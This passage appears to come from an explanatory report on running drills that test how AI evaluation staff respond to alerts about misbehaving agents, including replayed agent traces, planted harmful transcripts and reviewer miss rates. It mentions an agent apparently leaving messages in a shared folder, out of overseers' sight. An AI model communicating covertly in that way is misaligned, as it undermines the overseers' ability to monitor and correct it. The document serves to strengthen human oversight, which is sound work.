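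Drills also help a company check whether it can meet its deadlines. After 29 successful, independent drills, it can be about 95 per cent confident that at least nine in ten similar concerns will take no longer than the slowest drill. If that drill took five hours, the company has not shown that it can meet a four-hour limit, even if the average was under four hours.

### Drills for teams that test AI agents

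An AI evaluation team can run realistic drills with little effort by replaying an agent's recorded actions inside a sealed copy of the test environment. The on-call engineer sees the same alert a real breach would produce, but no misbehaving model is running and nothing can reach an outside server. The drill's controller times how long the engineer takes to open the alert, call the test lead and end the run. Staff can also draft the warning to the affected system's owner and find the right phone number, but the controller stops them before they dial.

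Some drills should begin with a person rather than an alert. A contractor might mention in the team chat that an agent seems to be using a shared folder to leave messages. The controller then watches whether anyone opens a case from the remark. A longer drill could imitate what went wrong at OpenAI between May and July 2026. In it, one team receives an observation that looks harmless, and a few weeks later another team gets an alert about the same folder. The drill succeeds if the second team finds the earlier observation before deciding whether to restart.

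Reviewers who read transcripts need a different exercise, because they may miss problems they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images (*Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, 2005). The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues later reduced the problem with short bursts of practice in which targets were common and volunteers got feedback on their answers (*Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, 2007). Airports use a related method, inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners check.

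A test lead could mix known harmful transcripts into the reviewers' queue and tell reviewers each time whether they had caught one. If a team has about 2,100 alerts to check, of which 95 are real, planting another 100 would add 25 hours of review at 15 minutes each. It would also raise the share of alerts that deserve escalation from 4.5 to 8.9 per cent and give the team a way to estimate how often reviewers miss harmful transcripts. If reviewers catch 92 of the 100, they are probably missing between 4 and 15 per cent of similar cases. But real misbehaviour may be unlike anything in the planted set, so the true miss rate could be higher.

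AI companies have published more about testing their software than about testing their staff. OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face attack measured how soon its new system would have raised an alert, but did not test what the person on call would have done next. In the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to run exercises for incidents such as the theft of a model's weights or the need to pause training. No company appears to have published how many planted concerns its staff escalated, or how long each step took. A company could publish both figures, along with the number of drills, without revealing anything about its models.
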